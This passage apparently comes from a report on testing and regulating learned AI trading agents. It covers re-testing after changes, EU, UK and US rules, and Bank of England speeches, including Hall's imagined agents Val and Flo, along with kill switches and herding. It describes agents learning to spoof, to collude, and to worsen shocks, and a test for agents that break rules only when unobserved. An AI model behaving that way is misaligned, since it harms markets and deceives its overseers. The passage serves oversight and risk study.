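Another team can use this record to rerun the training and check whether the agent's behaviour is typical of the setup. Rerunning the training may not produce the same policy, even with the same seed, so the firm also has to keep the trained policy.

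### Which changes need new tests

Repeating every test after every small change would be slow and expensive. The table suggests a minimum for each kind of change.

| Change | Why the old approval may no longer hold | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Reward weight | A different policy may now score highest | Profit, manipulation and coordination |
| Cost model | The most profitable trade size changes | Profit under old and new costs, and with market impact switched off |
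| Data window | The agent may forget how to trade in a crash | Profit on unused data, and simulated crashes |
| Algorithm or seed | The same reward can produce a different policy | Several seeds, then profit, manipulation and coordination |
| Base language model | Its habits differ, and it may remember the test period | Profit on data from after its training, and scenarios that put it under pressure |
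| Prompt | The prompt is part of the objective | Many rewordings, scenarios with pressure, and herding among copies |
| New venue | Fees, queues and other traders differ | Fills and costs, and manipulation with traders who use that order book |
| Continued learning | The policy changes without a new release, and its data include the effects of its own orders | Regular comparison with the approved version, manipulation, and coordination with learning on |
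| Position limit or stop rule | The agent may have learned to rely on the old limit | Profit, and behaviour close to the limit |

A change that looks minor can greatly alter the agent's behaviour. In the earlier example with three policies, raising the drawdown weight from 1.2 to 1.3 replaces policy A, which has an 8% drawdown, with the much calmer policy B.

A quick first check is to give the old and new versions of the agent the same 10,000 market situations and compare their orders. These situations should include crashes, because two versions can place the same orders on every ordinary day and differ only when prices collapse. If the orders differ greatly, the new version should go through the full tests, even if the developer expected no difference.

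### Watching the approved agent

Profit can take years of live trading to show that a strategy has stopped working. Turnover, order size, inventory, cancellations and the gap between simulated and real fills give faster warnings.

Suppose an agent's daily turnover in testing averaged 20% of its portfolio, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. If days are independent, a five-day average has a standard error of 4/√5, or about 1.8 points. Staff could investigate when that average exceeds 25.4%, which is three standard errors above the testing average. A week of data is enough to notice such a change, though the cause may be harmless, such as a busy week of company results.

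### What the law requires

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), often called RTS 6, sets the EU's testing rules for firms that trade by algorithm. Before a firm deploys or substantially updates an algorithm, it must establish methods for developing and testing it, and a person chosen by senior management must authorise the deployment or update. The methods must cover design, performance, record-keeping and approval. The firm must also assess and validate its systems every year. It stays fully responsible when it buys software, so a firm that builds a trading agent on a commercial language model can't pass these duties to the model's developer.

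RTS 6 does not mention AI, but the EU's markets regulator did so in a non-binding briefing for national supervisors in February 2026 (ESMA, 2026). According to a law firm's summary, Linklaters' *MiFID II*, firms must test each strategy before deployment and after any material change. CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* describes a material change as anything that may alter the algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance, and says that firms should timestamp, approve and record it. Retraining an agent would normally count as a material change under that description, even if nobody has edited the code.

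The briefing also warns about small changes that add up. Suppose each weekly update raises an agent's average order size by 2%, and the firm re-tests only when a new version differs from the previous one by more than 5%. The firm never re-tests, and after a year the average order is 2.8 times as large. If the firm instead compares each version with the approved one, the third update triggers a test.

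Some of the required tests reveal little about a learned agent's conduct. Linklaters notes that firms should show their systems can handle twice the highest trading volume of the past six months, but an agent can pass this test and still spoof. The EU's AI Act adds little here because it does not class AI-based algorithmic trading as high-risk.

The UK kept RTS 6 when it left the EU, and the FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) still requires firms to set testing methods first. The FCA, the UK's conduct regulator, also enforces rules on market abuse and senior managers' personal responsibilities. Under its certification regime, firms must check that staff who approve or monitor trading algorithms are fit for the job.

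The US Securities and Exchange Commission's market access rule requires brokers that send orders to an exchange to have controls that block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or look like errors. Brokers must keep these controls under their own authority. The rule applies however a trader produced the order. The SEC first enforced it against Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes in August 2012 after a faulty software update. The rule can limit this kind of damage, but it doesn't require anyone to check what an agent has learned from its reward.

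Banks have further duties to manage model risk. In principles issued in 2011, US regulators asked banks to have people independent of the developers challenge each model, and to keep comparing its output with real results. The UK issued its own principles for banks in 2023. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, writes in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026) that the UK principles apply to any technology but deliberately include factors relevant to AI. Guidance for banks does not directly cover independent hedge funds or trading firms, which may be just as likely to use a learned agent.

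### When nobody intended the manipulation

Suppose an agent like Byrd's learns to spoof on a real exchange. Its developer rewarded it only for profit after costs and did not program it to deceive anyone. Whether anyone has broken the law depends on where the exchange is.

In the EU and the UK, the civil ban on market manipulation covers orders that give, or are likely to give, a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price. The regulator doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to mislead, so a firm can be liable for behaviour that its agent learned by itself. US futures law defines spoofing by the intent to cancel an order before it fills. At the 2015 trial that led to the first US criminal conviction for spoofing, the trader Michael Coscia's programmer testified that Coscia had wanted the large orders to work as a decoy. An agent trained on profit could learn the same tactic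 without its developer asking for it.

If García Arenas's test shows that the agent does better when its large order does not fill, this looks like evidence of purpose. But the purpose would be the program's, and a court would still have to connect it to what a person knew or wanted.

The firm's own tests could provide that connection. If they showed that the agent's profit vanished whenever its large orders were blocked, and a manager deployed it anyway, the manager would find it hard to claim ignorance. This gives firms a reason to avoid such tests. The European testing rules weaken that incentive, because failing to test properly is itself a breach.

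Responsibility is clearest inside a regulated firm. The firm is accountable for its orders, and UK regulators can also act against a senior manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach. The approval record is the best evidence of those steps. Responsibility is less clear when members of the public write the prompts, as the 3,505 people who funded cryptocurrency agents in early 2026 did. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank of England sees unresolved questions about accountability, liability and compensation for agents that act for consumers.

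### Hall's two imagined traders

Jonathan Hall, a former trader, is an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which looks for risks to the whole UK financial system. In *Monsters in the deep?*, a speech at the University of Exeter, Hall (2024) imagined two trading agents built on deep neural networks and asked how each could harm the market. He stressed that he was describing possible future agents and had not seen such behaviour in the market.

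Hall called the first agent Val. It learns from past prices and economic data to estimate what an asset is worth, then buys when the price is too low and sells when it is too high. Its managers add risk limits and may fine-tune it by choosing between pairs of its proposed actions. Hall pointed out that this fine-tuning produces a reward function nobody knows, because the managers never write it down.

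If Val performs better than human traders, investors move their money to it and the humans leave the market. Prices become more accurate, but the market may become brittle. Hall compared this with an image-recognition network that confidently labelled a panda as a gibbon after a change to the picture too small for people to see. A tiny price change could make Val switch from buying to selling heavily, and its managers might not know whether it had made an error or found something real. As more money follows one strategy, traders also need to borrow more to keep their returns up. Hall recalled the hedge fund LTCM, which had Nobel laureates among its founders and nearly collapsed in 1998.

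Hall expected agents like Val to make traders more alike over time, although he accepted that they might increase diversity at first. His concern has some support so far, since all of those user-funded cryptocurrency agents used the same language model. But they had different instructions, and Hall noted that different data and time horizons could keep agents diverse.

The other agent, Flo, ignores fair value and studies what other traders are about to do. Hall thought that agents of this kind could learn to collude without anyone asking them to, and cited an earlier version of Dou and colleagues' study. He also suggested that Flo might learn that unstable markets offer the largest profits. It would then have a reason to make a shock worse, and staff might see no sign of this until a shock arrived. Mizuta's evolved program and Dou's planning agents behaved somewhat similarly, in that both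 profited from price moves they had helped to cause, but neither experiment tested whether an agent would worsen a shock that began elsewhere.

### Hall's proposed safeguards

Hall called for extensive training, tests in simulated markets with several learning agents, tight limits on risk, and constant monitoring. A manager who relies on a simplified explanation of a network is still responsible when the network does something the explanation did not predict. He said it is safer to use deep learning to find trading signals and a more predictable algorithm to act on them. He understood that firms were already doing this, which fits what the AFM found in 2023.

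He also proposed training agents on the regulator's rule book. The idea came from a method Anthropic published in 2022, in which a model revises its answers according to written principles. This could work for a trader built on a language model, but a small network that receives prices and inventory can't read a rule book. Its developer has to turn each rule into a blocked action or an imperfect penalty like Byrd's for spoofing.

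Hall wanted tests to show whether an agent values compliance or has only learned not to get caught. A developer can run the same scenarios with and without a notice that someone is watching. If a language-model trader breaks the rules in 1% of runs with the notice and 20% without it, the notice prevents 19 of every 20 violations, which suggests that in those cases the agent holds back mainly to avoid detection. Similar rates would be reassuring but not conclusive, because the model may recognise both versions as tests.

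His last proposal was to use stress tests to learn how agents react to shocks, as well as whether they survive them. Suppose that whenever the price falls by 1%, an agent sells enough to push it down by another 0.3%, and reacts to that fall in the same way. An outside shock of 1% then becomes

1 + 0.3 + 0.09 + … = 1/(1 − 0.3) ≈ 1.43%.

This might be acceptable for one agent, but several such agents could each pass the same stress test on their own and still cause a large fall together. With three, each round of selling is 0.9 times the size of the one before, and the total fall is 10%. With four, each round is larger than the last, and the fall continues until the agents reach their limits or other buyers step in.

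### The Bank of England's work since 2024

In October 2025 Hall told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that point (Les Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). He named herding as one risk to watch. In November 2026 he warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

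In a June speech, *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. She was concerned that many trading agents might respond to the same trigger in the same way, especially if their objectives drifted from the original ones or from public policy goals. Regulators therefore need to know whether the financial system can observe and contain the agents' combined behaviour, as well as whether each firm uses its models properly.

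She suggested studying whether an agent's objective could include public goals. This might mean reducing the agent's reward when its trades worsen a price fall. Such a penalty would be another proxy, and the regulator would have to choose its weight. If the penalty discouraged all selling in a falling market, agents might sell earlier or refuse to buy.

The Bank is studying herding with the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) and Germany's central bank. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market in which language models act as portfolio managers and researchers compare their choices with those of rule-based managers. The aim is to find out what makes the models' decisions more or less correlated. The project began in June 2026 and is still under way. Its design is better suited to studying herding than to studying spoofing or coordination between reinforcement-learning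 agents, which both depend on individual orders.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (26 November 2026) says recent incidents have illustrated how hard it is to align and control both single agents and groups of them. According to Business Quarter, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee thinks the use of such agents in systemically important functions is still limited, and that safeguards should grow with the authority firms give the agents. The committee also thinks agents could strain markets even if each one does what its owner intended.

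In a survey that the Bank and the FCA published in October, 80% of the financial firms that completed the full survey used agents to support decisions that people controlled, 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, and 22% had agents with conditional autonomy. Only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. These figures cover all kinds of financial work, so the share of firms whose agents place trades could be much lower.

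### Limits, stop rules and kill switches

A position limit caps how much an agent can hold, a stop rule halts it after a set loss, and a kill switch lets staff cancel its orders and shut it down. EU rules require firms to have a kill function. Hall argued that trading agents need internal stop limits, human oversight and a kill switch because nobody can make them fully predictable.

These controls limit the damage but don't change the agent's objective. With a position limit of $10 million, a price fall of 8% costs at most $800,000. But an agent that has learned a bad policy and loses its daily maximum of $100,000 every day will lose $2 million in 20 trading days without breaking its daily limit. A position limit also does little against spoofing, because a spoofer tries to cancel its large orders before they fill. A limit on the size of unfilled orders would be more useful.

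An agent can even learn to take more risk because of a stop rule. Suppose the simulator closes every losing trade at a loss of exactly $4, and the agent can make an overnight bet with an equal chance of gaining or losing $10. In the simulator, the bet earns $3 on average. On an exchange, where the price can jump past the stop, it earns nothing on average. The developer should let simulated prices jump too.

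A kill switch cancels orders, but the firm still owns whatever the agent bought. Staff need a tested way to sell it, perhaps with a simple hand-written program, and need to decide in advance who may press the switch.

Controls that are sensible for one firm can cause trouble when many firms use them at once. Suppose ten market makers each offer to buy 1,000 shares at the best price, and seven of them shut down when volatility passes the same threshold. Before the shutdown, an order to sell 8,000 shares would have traded entirely at the best bid. Now only 3,000 shares can, and the other 5,000 push the price down, which raises volatility and may shut down the remaining three. Hall cited flash crashes, in which similar stop-loss practices produced waves of selling, as a precedent. Firms can reduce this risk by using different thresholds and by cutting order sizes in steps before they stop.

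Breeden raised the possibility of market-wide guardrails that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a crash. Unlike many separate shutdowns, a market-wide pause stops sellers as well as buyers. In the US flash crash of 6 May 2010, many automated traders withdrew as prices fell. The exchange then paused trading in the main share-index future for five seconds, and the future's price began to recover soon afterwards. This is only one episode, but it suggests that the exchange is better placed than each firm separately to stop trading as a last resort. A longer pause, however, can leave traders unable to sell when they urgently need cash.

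### Do the existing rules suffice?

The industry has a reasonable case that existing rules are enough. Firms must already test their algorithms, supervise them and answer for their orders, whatever technology they use. They also have reason to be careful because an unpredictable agent can lose them money. Breeden wrote to Parliament that many respondents to a 2022 consultation saw no regulatory barriers to adopting AI safely, and that firms at later meetings supported the current framework. Hall doubted that regulators needed to require training on the rule book, because managers are already responsible for making their algorithms comply.

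But the respondents' view concerned barriers, and a rule that does not stop firms from adopting AI may still fail to protect the market from it. Breeden said in June that the existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents", and that a person cannot realistically check every action an agent takes. In the same month, the FCA's chief executive said in *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* (Rathi, 2026) that AI is evolving faster than traditional regulation and that the FCA is giving more weight to risks across the whole system.

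The industry's case is fairly strong for a single agent at a European firm, because the testing duty applies to it and the civil law on manipulation does not require intent. The case is much weaker for behaviour that appears only when several firms' agents trade together. A firm can test its agent against copies and invented rivals, but its real competitors won't hand over their policies. A regulator could ask each firm for a frozen copy of its agent's policy and run the copies together in one simulator. Firms would object to revealing valuable secrets, and the results would only be as good as the simulator, but no single firm can run that test.
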